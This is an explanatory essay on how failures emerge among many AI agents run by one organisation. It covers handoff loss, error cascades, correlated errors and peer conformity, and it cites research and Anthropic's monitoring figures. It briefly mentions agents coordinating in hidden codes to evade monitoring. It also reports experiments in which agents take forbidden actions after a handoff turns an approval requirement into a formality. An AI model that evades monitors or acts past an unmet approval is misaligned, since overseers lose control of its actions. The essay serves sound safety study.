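# When one organisation runs many AI agents: how failures emerge, and why full control does not prevent them

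## What one organisation controls when it runs many agents

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step towards a goal, the software around it carries out the step (for example, by running a command or sending an email), and the model uses the result to plan the next step. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers a question and stops. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. Companies now run agents to write code, answer staff requests and manage calendars. A company that governs all of its agents can configure, test, inspect and stop every one of them, but the agents together can still fail in ways that none of them does alone.

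Two documents from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, supply most of the vocabulary for this problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, July 2025) is written for organisations that control how every one of their agents is set up and where it runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026) extends the analysis to agents that deal with partners, customers and strangers outside the organisation. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources supported the first document and funded the second. Both are guidance based on other people's experiments and some conversations with industry, so their framework is good for sorting failures but much weaker as a guide to how often each one happens.

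An instance is one running copy of an agent. A company may write one set of instructions for a coding agent and start twenty copies, each with its own context, meaning the text available to the model at that moment. One copy may have read a file that another has never opened, so Reid and colleagues count each instance as a separate agent. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one agent writes and another reads. Links through files need a shared environment, meaning the files, memory, tools and infrastructure through which agents can affect one another without a message. These links are the easiest to overlook, because an engineer who lists the messages between agents will not find them.

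### One company and its agents

A hypothetical company of 800 people sells booking software to hotels. Its help-desk agent takes tickets from staff, resets passwords and grants access to internal systems. Six coding agents edit the same codebase, sometimes under an orchestrator. Each employee has a personal productivity agent that reads and writes their email, calendar and documents. The company buys the underlying model from a vendor.

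Reid and colleagues list commercial products for each kind of agent, including Moveworks for the help desk, Anthropic's Claude Code for programming and Microsoft's Scout for office work. They would classify the company's system as singular governance, their term for one organisation governing every agent and the environment the agents share.

"Full control" of such a system is really a bundle of separate powers. The company sets objectives: it writes the instructions, and can tell the help-desk agent to close tickets fast or to check with a manager first. An instruction only influences what the model does, though, since the agent still has to interpret it when a ticket arrives that nobody had in mind. Permissions are firmer. If the company gives the help-desk agent no access to the payroll system, the software refuses the action whatever the model produces. (This holds for the agent's own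 access. Asking a better-connected agent to do the job is another matter.)

Because the company controls every agent, it can test them all together in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real environment, before deploying them, although such a trial leaves a good deal unknown. It can also record what each agent received, did and passed on, and compare the records, but the logs contain only what somebody chose to record, and people read only a small part of them. Finally, the company can shut down an agent, withdraw its access or return a half-finished job to an earlier state, though it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. If the agent has started other agents, the shutdown has to reach those too.

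Singular governance gives the company the authority to do all this, but the company still has to build the sandbox and the logging system, and it may use only two of the powers it has.

The company usually does not control how the model is trained. The vendor chooses the training data, decides which behaviour to reward, and decides when a new version replaces the old. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent skill of agents to work inside the firms that train the models, particularly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check and training strengthens whatever succeeded. They also trace some weaknesses to training. Vendors train models to be agreeable to users, which also makes agents inclined to go along with other agents. Vendors train models mostly on conversations with one person at a time, which prepares them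 poorly for keeping one employee's information from another. The company can write better prompts and tighten permissions to limit these habits, but it cannot remove them through training.

Reid and colleagues hold that a company that rents its model can still govern its agents alone. They treat the company and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, and they define singular governance by authority over the system, without requiring the company to operate every control itself. That convention is reasonable, and few companies would qualify without it, but it obscures the vendor's influence over the agents. If all the agents call the latest version of the vendor's model, an update can change the behaviour of the help-desk agent, the coding agents and 800 productivity agents on the same day, even if the company changes nothing it wrote.

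### How organisations deploy agents in 2026

In 2025 Reid and colleagues expected agents in different departments to start communicating with one another. For example, when a new employee joined, a human resources agent would deal directly with the IT agents that set up access and the finance agents that set up pay. By mid-2026 this had not happened at the organisations they consulted, which included online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. These organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to coordinate.

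Coding was the exception, because commercial coding agents start worker agents and give them parts of a job to do in parallel. Some customer-facing systems also chain agents together, with a router that passes a query to a specialist. But often only one agent is active at a time and the specialist receives the whole conversation, so there is little room for misunderstanding. Elsewhere, agents interacted by accident, through the documents, calendars and codebases their users shared.

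This picture is open to question. The document thanks ten people for their help on industry practice and calls its result a snapshot, and ServiceNow already sells an orchestrator, presumably with some customers, that coordinates specialist agents across departments. Still, the finding matters for a company like the one above. Suppose a sales manager's productivity agent writes up a meeting and records in a shared document that a release has moved to Thursday. A coding agent reads the shared document and reorders its work. The two agents form a multi-agent system by any definition, but nobody at the company designed, drew or tested it.

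Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs agents at the large end of the scale. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, an average of over a thousand a day for each running agent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, proposes public measures of AI development, including one on how well people can oversee and interrupt the agents working on the company's systems.

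The same figures show how much a single owner can control. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those a week go to a person.

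Anthropic reported these numbers about itself, and it is an unusual case because it trains the model its agents run on, which is the one power its customers lack. The 30,000 figure counts agents and doesn't show how many of them interact. Two agents that edit the same calendar make a multi-agent system, while 30,000 that never touched the same file would be 30,000 separate systems. The figure does show that a single organisation can already run too many agents for any person to follow what each one is doing.

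### Why safe agents need not make a safe system

The central claim of the 2025 document is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". A system can fail even when none of its parts is faulty, as the example of a hypothetical retailer shows.

The retailer buys a coat for $40 and sells it for $60, and it sells 80 a week. Its stock agent must never let coats run out, so it keeps six weeks of sales, or 480 coats, in the warehouse. Its pricing agent must clear surplus, so every four weeks it takes 10% off the price if the warehouse holds more than 400 coats. Each agent behaves well when tested alone. With the price fixed, the stock agent fills the warehouse to 480 coats and keeps it there. With a human buyer who orders 80 coats a week, the pricing agent cuts the price once, to $54. Sales rise to 100 a week, and four weeks later stock is down to 400, so the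 agent makes no more cuts.

Together, the two agents never reach a stable price or stock level. The cut to $54 lifts sales to 100 a week, so the stock agent fills the warehouse to 600 coats. The pricing agent sees 600 coats and cuts the price to $48.60. Sales rise to 125 a week, and the stock agent raises the stock to 750. A third cut, to $43.74, lifts sales to 155 a week and stock to 930. The fourth takes the price to $39.37, which is less than the retailer pays for each coat. The retailer now loses money on every sale, and the stock agent keeps ordering more coats as sales rise.

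Neither agent made an error, and a more capable pricing agent with the same job and the same view of the warehouse could well do the same. The failure comes from the combination, because each agent's output is the other's input and the two targets cannot both be met. Someone who read the two instructions side by side might notice the conflict, since 480 is more than 400. It would be much harder to notice with fifty agents and instructions written in ordinary prose instead of numbers. Reid and colleagues call such failures mixed-motive dynamics, in which agents pursue individually rational objectives and reach a result that is bad for the whole. They stress that this can happen even when one organisation governs everything.

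The retailer's loss is an emergent failure, meaning that interaction between agents produces it and no agent shows it when tested alone. Many other multi-agent failures start with one agent's mistake. Suppose the help-desk agent at the software company answers a ticket by inventing a rule that contractors keep their access for 90 days, and saves the answer to the staff handbook. A coding agent later reads the handbook and writes the 90 days into the program that manages accounts. The link between the two agents turns a wrong answer to one person into a wrong setting for everybody. Reid and colleagues say that many, though not all, of the failures they examine spread or enlarge a single agent's error in this way.

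A company's fix should depend on whether the failure came from one agent's mistake or from the interaction between agents. A more reliable help-desk agent would have prevented the 90-day rule, so improving single agents benefits the whole system. It would not help the retailer, who has to change one of the two objectives or let one agent take account of the other. In real cases, a small mistake often starts the failure and an interaction between agents sustains it long after anyone would have expected a correction.

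All of this can happen without an agent that schemes. In 2025, Reid and colleagues focused mostly on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, because they judged that most of the risk to organisations at the time came from models that were not capable enough. They added that this could change as models improved, and by 2026 their list of concerns included agents that coordinate in hidden codes to evade monitoring.

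### Where singular governance ends

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they have agreed on or a platform has set. In open environments, there is no common authority. A system therefore moves out of singular governance as soon as its agents interact with one outside agent.

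Suppose the software company opens its help desk to hotels. It designed the service for people, but one hotel manager uses an AI browser, a web browser with an agent inside it, and has the agent ask the questions. Unlike with its own agents, the company did not set this agent's objective and cannot see its permissions, put it in the sandbox, read its logs or shut it down. It can do little more than refuse the agent's messages or close the hotel's account. The company also deals with an outside agent when a supplier uses one to send invoices and chase payment by email, because an employee's productivity agent will read the email.

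Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a new tier through its own decisions about where to deploy. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that a company may wrongly classify a system as singular because it expects a human on the other side. In that case, the hotel manager's decision to use an agent moves the company into the new tier without any decision of its own.

Governance can also be federated within a single company. Reid and colleagues allow an "organisation" to mean any unit with governing authority, down to a division or a team, and they give productivity agents that work across internal boundaries as an example of federated governance. So the software company is under singular governance only if somebody has authority over the help-desk agent, the coding agents and the productivity agents together. If IT runs the help-desk agent, engineering runs the coding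 agents, each department runs its own share of the productivity agents, and no one can overrule all of them, then the company does not have singular governance, even though it owns every agent.

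## How misunderstandings and errors pass from agent to agent

A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or result to another. The receiving agent usually cannot see what the sender read or tried, so it infers any missing context from the message, the files it can open and what its model learned in training. A company that governs both agents can read every message between them and still end up with the wrong flight or a warehouse full of unwanted stock, because the error often comes from information the message left out.

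### From what one agent knows to what the next one does

An agent can pass on only what it has worked out, and agents often hand over unfinished work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost in such handovers, using 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. In one game, the player has to work out that two of the four lamps show where to set two dials. Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters. The designer's own note stated all the rules of each game within that limit, and the weakest model won about 96% of lives with it. Yet for all six models, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

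Changing the agent did no harm in itself, since the chain did as well as the single agent when each newcomer received the complete record of earlier lives. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. No single writer could see a rule that takes several lives to notice, so the notes filled up with guesses about what had ended the last life.

An agent can understand a situation correctly and still write a message that loses the important part. Suppose a reviewing agent finds that nobody has given security approval for sending a document to a supplier. A summary of this finding then describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent notes that approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example and reports 1,296 trials in which the reviewer had correctly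 found the obstacle. When the handoff carried the finding over directly, the next agent never chose the forbidden action. When the handoff treated the obstacle as somebody else's to settle, it stopped working as an obstacle in 76.7% of trials, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the obstacle more often (97.2%) but led to the forbidden action less often (31.9%).

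The tasks were artificial, and the experimenters told the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to let mere caveats delay it. A more cautious instruction would lower the rate of forbidden actions, but the handoff would still turn requirements into caveats just as often.

The receiver then has to interpret what it gets. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which an agent that manages an electricity grid tells a public communications agent that a substation is now "stable". Both agents use the word correctly by the standards of their own field. The grid agent means that the substation is out of immediate danger but too fragile for a full load. The communications agent takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

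A receiving agent can also guess at missing information when it could have asked for it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, describe a real run in which a supervisor agent tried to log in to a service that a phone agent managed. The phone agent had documentation on the username format but did not share it, and the supervisor did not ask. One sentence from either agent would have fixed the problem, but the login kept failing until the whole task failed.

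An agent can reason correctly and then fail to act on its conclusion. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will leave the login code alone because another agent is editing it, and then edits the login code. Any agent that read the plan will arrange its work around a decision the first agent did not carry out.

### Booking a flight by message and by form

Reid and colleagues use a travel booking to compare two ways of handing over a job. A contractor going to a conference in Sydney the following week asks the company's general-purpose chatbot to arrange flights and a nearby hotel for two nights. The chatbot looks up the dates and venue and passes the job to a booking agent.

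In the first version, one agent tells the booking agent in a plain sentence that an employee needs flights and two nights' accommodation for the conference. The sentence is accurate but omits where the traveller lives and what class of ticket the company will pay for. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive flying from head office, which is usually right. Nothing in the message contradicts this assumption, so the agent buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

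In the second version, the chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. Two fields are empty, so the booking agent stops and sends the chatbot back to the contractor. Engineers call this a structured handoff. The sender has to use a set format, and a program can check whether the message complies, so the company no longer relies on the booking agent to notice that something is missing.

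Reid and colleagues admit that the free-text version may look badly designed, so the example slightly overstates the form's advantage. It also assumes that the chatbot leaves the airport field blank. If the chatbot instead fills in the head-office airport, because most staff fly from there, the form arrives complete but wrong. The chatbot has then made the guess instead of the booking agent, and a complete form may attract less suspicion than a vague sentence did. A program can check that the airport code exists and that the date is in the future, but not that this contractor lives near that airport.

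Forms have other limits. A field labelled "status" with the value "stable" would have caused the same blackout, unless the designer had defined the word or asked for the safe load in megawatts. If the contractor's engagement ends the day before the conference, a form with no field for end dates will leave that out. Whoever designs the form has to foresee which facts will matter, and companies use agents partly because they cannot foresee every request.

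### How often handoffs fail

The most widely cited count of failures comes from Cemri and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley. Six experts read about 150 traces (full records of what the agents in a run wrote and did) from five systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The experts started without a list of failures to look for and grouped what they found into 14 types. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

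OpenAI's o1 model applied the labels to all 1,642 traces from seven open-source systems. In a comparison with human labels, o1 found 77% of the failures people had marked, and people had also marked about 83% of the failures it found. That is decent accuracy for automated labelling, but it means every figure below is approximate.

| Group | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
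| | Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| | Departing from the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Going ahead on a guess instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
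| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Checking | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100% because they are percentages of the failures, not of all runs. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The coordination group accounts for 32% of the failures. Reid and colleagues rely on this figure when they write that about one failure in three was miscoordination between agents. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 36.94% for the same group, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

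One in three is probably too high an estimate for handoff failures, because the largest type in the group, acting against stated reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information, ignoring another agent and failing to ask add up to less than 10%. But these failures may matter more than one would expect from how rare they are, because Cemri and colleagues found withheld information almost only in failed runs, while poor checking was also common in successful ones.

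The sample is also an odd basis for a company's plans. The researchers decided how many runs to collect from each system, and three of the seven systems supply 83% of the traces. About a quarter of the runs (400) used two open models, one of them a small version of CodeLlama, and o1 marked repeated steps 327 times in those runs. A different mix of models could easily have put another failure at the top of the table. The tasks were things like writing a chess program or solving a mathematics problem, and none involved help-desk tickets or staff calendars. Cemri and colleagues looked at Manus, a commercial agent product, but left it out because its owner does not provide full traces.

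*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the systems in the collection shared an orchestrator and workspace, and that some of the 14 types, such as repeated steps and lost conversation history, depend on that setup. These failures do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context, but failure to ask for clarification becomes a bigger problem. At the hypothetical software company, the six coding agents resemble the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, but the 800 productivity agents do not.

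The strongest models in the collection, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind those of late 2026. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to runs on three later models. Wrong checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. So at least one of the failure types still occurs in later models, but no comparable count exists for handoffs between current agents inside a company. Liu's games used current models, and a stronger model still lost knowledge in the chain, but only on harder games.

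### How one wrong figure spreads

A misunderstanding between two agents may stay between them, but in a cascade, later agents accept the error and build on it. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented manufacturer that runs four agents in a row. The forecasting agent analyses the market well but misreads a bar chart in a sales report, taking "10.5K units" for "105K units". The procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The planning agent takes workers off other products and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states, and the company has committed millions by the time a manager notices.

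Only the forecasting agent made a mistake in the ordinary sense. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes statements that are false about the world from statements that contradict the instructions or material an agent was working from. The forecasting agent contradicted its material, so anyone who compared its output with the chart would have caught the error. The procurement agent followed its input correctly. If the company checks each agent's output only against that agent's input, it will find one error at the first step and none afterwards, however large the damage has become.

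The error also appears better supported as it passes from agent to agent. The planning agent receives a forecast of 105,000 units and a confirmation that materials for 105,000 units are on the way. These look like two separate pieces of evidence, but both come from the same misread chart. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports something similar in a forecasting experiment, where agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

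Some simple arithmetic shows why long chains are fragile. Let p be the chance that an agent does its own step correctly, and let c be the share of errors that somebody catches and corrects before the next step. An error then gets through a step with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n

If six agents work in a chain and each is right 95% of the time, the chain succeeds in 73.5% of runs without any correction. Correcting half of the errors at each step raises this to 85.9%, and correcting nine-tenths raises it to 97.0%. Correcting half of the errors has the same effect here as halving every agent's error rate, so a company that cannot retrain its vendor's model can get the same benefit from better checks.

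The formula assumes that the chance of making an error and the chance of catching it are the same at each step, whatever happened at the others. Real chains break this assumption. One badly worded ticket may cause errors by all six agents, so errors are concentrated in the same runs and more of the other runs are error-free than the formula predicts. A checker that shares the worker's model tends to miss the same errors, so a second check can add much less than its score suggests. An agent may also have a lower p late in a long job, because models follow instructions less reliably as their context fills up.

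The formula also treats every uncaught error as fatal, although Cemri and colleagues found failures in many successful runs, and it leaves out how much harm an error does. It is useful for showing how fast small error rates add up, but it should not be used to promise a success rate.

### How much later agents repair

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, roughly estimates the two quantities in the formula from real runs. Three agents worked on each multiple-choice question in turn. A planner proposed an answer, an executor answered after seeing the planner's attempt, and a critic reviewed the result and gave the final answer. Barrak tested 673 questions on programming, logic and school or university entrance exams with eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 5,384 runs. Because every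 agent had to commit to an answer, Barrak could see at which step a run went wrong or recovered.

The planner was wrong in 901 runs, or 17%. Its error rate ranged from under 1% for Gemini on programming to 40% for GPT-4o on the exam questions. Based on the published accuracy figures, about 692 runs ended with a wrong answer, so the executor and the critic together reduced the number of errors by 23%, after accounting for the correct answers they changed to wrong ones.

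Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure, but this is partly a result of the experiment's design. The "planner" attempted the whole question, so if a question was too hard for it, the other two agents were likely to get it wrong as well, even if they ignored its answer. The experiment cannot show whether a bad first step would do more or less damage in an ordinary chain, where the first agent divides up the job and the others do the parts.

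In Barrak's study, later agents cut wrong answers by 40% on exam questions and 39% on programming, but only 9% on logic. These reductions fall far short of the nine-tenths that would make a long chain safe, but they are larger than the usual summary suggests. Reid and colleagues, for example, cite Barrak for the claim that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. The published repair rates range from 1.27% to 10.01%, depending on the model and role, but they fit the paper's other figures only if they are shares of all runs on the exam questions, most of which had no error to repair.

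Barrak also tested the value of a structured handoff. In a plain version of the chain, each agent passed on the question and a one-letter answer. The structured version added defined roles and a checked format. With three Claude agents on the programming questions, accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. Barrak credits the structured handoff, but Claude in the planner's role was already right on 96% of these questions before any handoff, compared with 54% when Claude answered them alone. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from how the structured version set the first agent to work. On the logic questions, the structured version never raised accuracy by more than four points and sometimes lowered it by a fraction of a point.

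### Forms, checks and rollback

Better evidence for forms comes from Sun and colleagues, who repaired damaged handoffs by writing four facts back into them: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what the agent may do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When the experimenters left out only the instruction to stop, the rate was 7%, but it was still zero when they left out any one of the other facts. However, the experimenters knew the truth and filled in the fields themselves. In a working system an agent has to fill them in, and it may be the same agent that had just described a requirement as a formality.

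Cemri and colleagues also compared two systems that build software, using the same model and tasks for both. MetaGPT, which gives its agents written procedures and has them produce standard documents, had 60% to 68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev, whose agents work by talking to each other. But MetaGPT had about one and a half times as many checking failures. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

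Reid and colleagues rank forms among the most valuable technical measures available, while Cemri and colleagues doubt that communication protocols will be enough, because agents fail to work out what other agents need to know. But the latter mean protocols that standardise how messages travel between products, whereas a booking form dictates what a message must contain. The designer of a good form works out in advance some of what the receiver will need to know, so the sender doesn't have to. This helps most with routine jobs, where the designer can do it once for a thousand bookings, and least with open-ended work.

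In Liu's experiments, having writers keep a structured ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open made little difference, because a writer cannot record a rule it has not discovered. Letting the writer read the full record of all earlier lives, while still limiting its notes to 300 characters, recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. One recent model's notes then contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%. A company that controls all its agents can easily do the same by keeping the records and having agents write each new summary from them instead of from the last summary.

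Fixed rules can also check a handoff without using a model. *Maat* (2026) proposes a layer of such rules, including one that requires every field to have a value and one that compares names and other details across successive handoffs. These rules take little computing, and an agent's arguments don't affect them. However, a consistency rule would have passed the order for 105,000 units, because all four agents used the same number. The manufacturer needed a rule that compared the forecast with something outside the chain, such as last year's sales, and stopped any order that had grown tenfold.

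Checking the final result against the original task is meant to catch what step-by-step checks miss. In ChatDev, a chess program could pass review because it compiled, even though it broke the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues changed the system so that work went back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that it had satisfied all the reviews. Successes on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from eight (25%) to 13 (40.6%), but on a larger, easier benchmark the gain was only two percentage points. In a second system, which solved mathematics problems, a new three-agent arrangement with a dedicated checker made no clear difference with GPT-4 and raised accuracy by about four and a half points with GPT-4o. Keeping the original arrangement and adding a checking step to its prompt raised accuracy by about five points with both models.

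Such a check catches only mistakes that contradict the original request. The contractor never named a departure airport, so a checker that compared the booking with the contractor's message would approve the flight from the wrong city. Similarly, a forecast of 105,000 units doesn't contradict "Plan production for next quarter", so the checker would have to go back and read the chart to find the error.

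A check on the final action can also hide a fault earlier in the chain. Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to verify that it had authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs remained damaged. A company in that position has prevented the immediate mistake, but it still has a file that describes a compulsory approval as a formality, which another agent may later read. It would do better to check the handoff as well as the action.

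When all of this fails, the company can roll the system back to a saved state. Reid and colleagues recommend taking regular checkpoints in long jobs and leaving a period in which a person can cancel, though they cite no test of how well either works. Rollback is easy for code and schedules but of little use for materials that suppliers have already shipped. The manufacturer would gain more from having its procurement agent hold the draft order for a day than from a perfect backup of the agent's memory. If the manufacturer does roll back, it needs a checkpoint from before the forecast of 105,000 units entered the system. If it returns only to the moment before the order, the forecast will still be there and the procurement agent will place the same order again.

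## Why several agents agree on a wrong answer

Companies often add more agents to catch the first one's mistakes, and people tend to treat agreement among them as confirmation. Suppose a coding agent at the hypothetical software company writes code to work out how many nights a guest stays. The code counts the hours from midnight on the day of arrival to midnight on the day of departure, divides by 24 and drops the remainder. The day the clocks go forward has only 23 hours, so a two-night stay that includes it lasts 47 hours, and the hotel bills the guest for one night. Three reviewing agents read the code and approve it.

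The reviewers may have agreed because they run on the same vendor's model and each missed the clock change separately. Agents that share a base model, training data or prompts form a monoculture and tend to make the same errors. Or one reviewer may have spotted the fault but approved the code because the other two had. That would be conformity, in which an agent shifts towards what its peers say or do, whether or not they are right. Either way, the result is a false consensus. The Gradient Institute's 2025 document lists monoculture and conformity as separate failures, and they need separate remedies. Hiding the reviewers' verdicts from one another prevents conformity, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all three made separately.

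### What a vote is worth when agents share errors

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. Each agent is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake tells you nothing about the others. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 94.2%

Now suppose all five agents fail together on 10% of cases because those cases involve something their shared model gets wrong. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each agent must be right on 88.9% of the remaining cases. The majority is then right 89.0% of the time overall. Adding voters helps only with the remaining cases, so the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 90% however many agents vote.

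| Five agents, each 80% accurate | Independent errors | All fail together on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| All five agree | 32.8% | 59.9% |
| Unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 16.7% |

The vote is still nine points more accurate than a single agent, but unanimity loses most of its value as evidence that an answer is right. Although a unanimous answer is wrong only about once in a thousand times when errors are independent, it is wrong one time in six with the shared weakness. Unanimous answers also become nearly twice as common, so the panel looks more reliable to anyone who only counts votes.

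Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. The method relies on the programmers making mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and ran every program on a million test cases.

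Even the least reliable program failed fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced only about 126. Some students had misunderstood the same things. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Similar teaching does not explain the overlap, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

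The published counts can be used to calculate how much voting would have helped. An average program failed about 700 tests in a million. If three programs picked at random had voted, at least two of them would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. A voting system would therefore have failed roughly 19 times less often than a single program, but more than 30 times as often as independent failures would predict.

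Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to their objections. The method fell out of wide use mainly because writing every program several times was so expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the method again. But if one model writes all the versions, they are even less independent than the students' programs were.

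Buying models from several vendors helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the smaller one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On the larger one, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. (Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer for organisations that deploy agents, attaches the 60% to the whole collection of over 350 models, but it belongs to the smaller leaderboard only.)

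Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accuracy had a larger effect on the smaller leaderboard. There, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by about two percentage points, while a typical increase in the accuracy of one model in the pair raised it by over five. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company that bought both could wrongly assume that their answers were independent.

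These percentages don't carry over directly to code or help-desk tickets. They measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, some of which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Where the answer key is wrong, the best models would all give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. Better models may therefore be converging somewhat less than the figures suggest. Even so, nearly every pair agreed more often than chance, so a company shouldn't assume that a second vendor's model makes independent mistakes.

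### How an agent responds to its peers' answers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had actors give an obviously wrong answer to a simple visual question, and showed that many people who answered after them would give the same answer. Researchers now run the same test on language models, with scripted peers in place of the actors.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models, all but one of them from 2024, 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered every question alone, and then again after six scripted peers had all given the same answer. In the simplest test, the peers were wrong. In the second, they were right for several rounds, to build up trust, and then wrong in the last. In the third, they were wrong for several rounds and then right in the last. The table takes the questions that the largest model in each of five families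 answered correctly alone, and shows what share of them the model then got wrong with peers present.

| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

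The last column measures something closer to the opposite of conformity, although Weng and colleagues report all three columns as conformity rates. A model that rejects its peers' right answer because they were wrong earlier is going against the group. The first two columns somewhat overstate peer influence because they count every switch from right to wrong, including switches to an answer that no peer had given. A model may also change some answers just because it is asked again.

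*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four families of small models with up to nine scripted peers. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, the accuracy of the main model studied fell sharply, and it fell further with more peers. In a control where the peers gave a random mixture of answers, accuracy hardly changed, so the drop came from the peers' unanimity rather than their mere presence.

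Zhu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence before any peers appeared, using the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Models were clearly more confident on the questions where they never conformed. Across 57 school and university subjects, the lower the model's accuracy in a subject, the more it conformed (a correlation of −0.78). An agent is therefore most likely to drop its own view on difficult questions, where a company most wants a second opinion.

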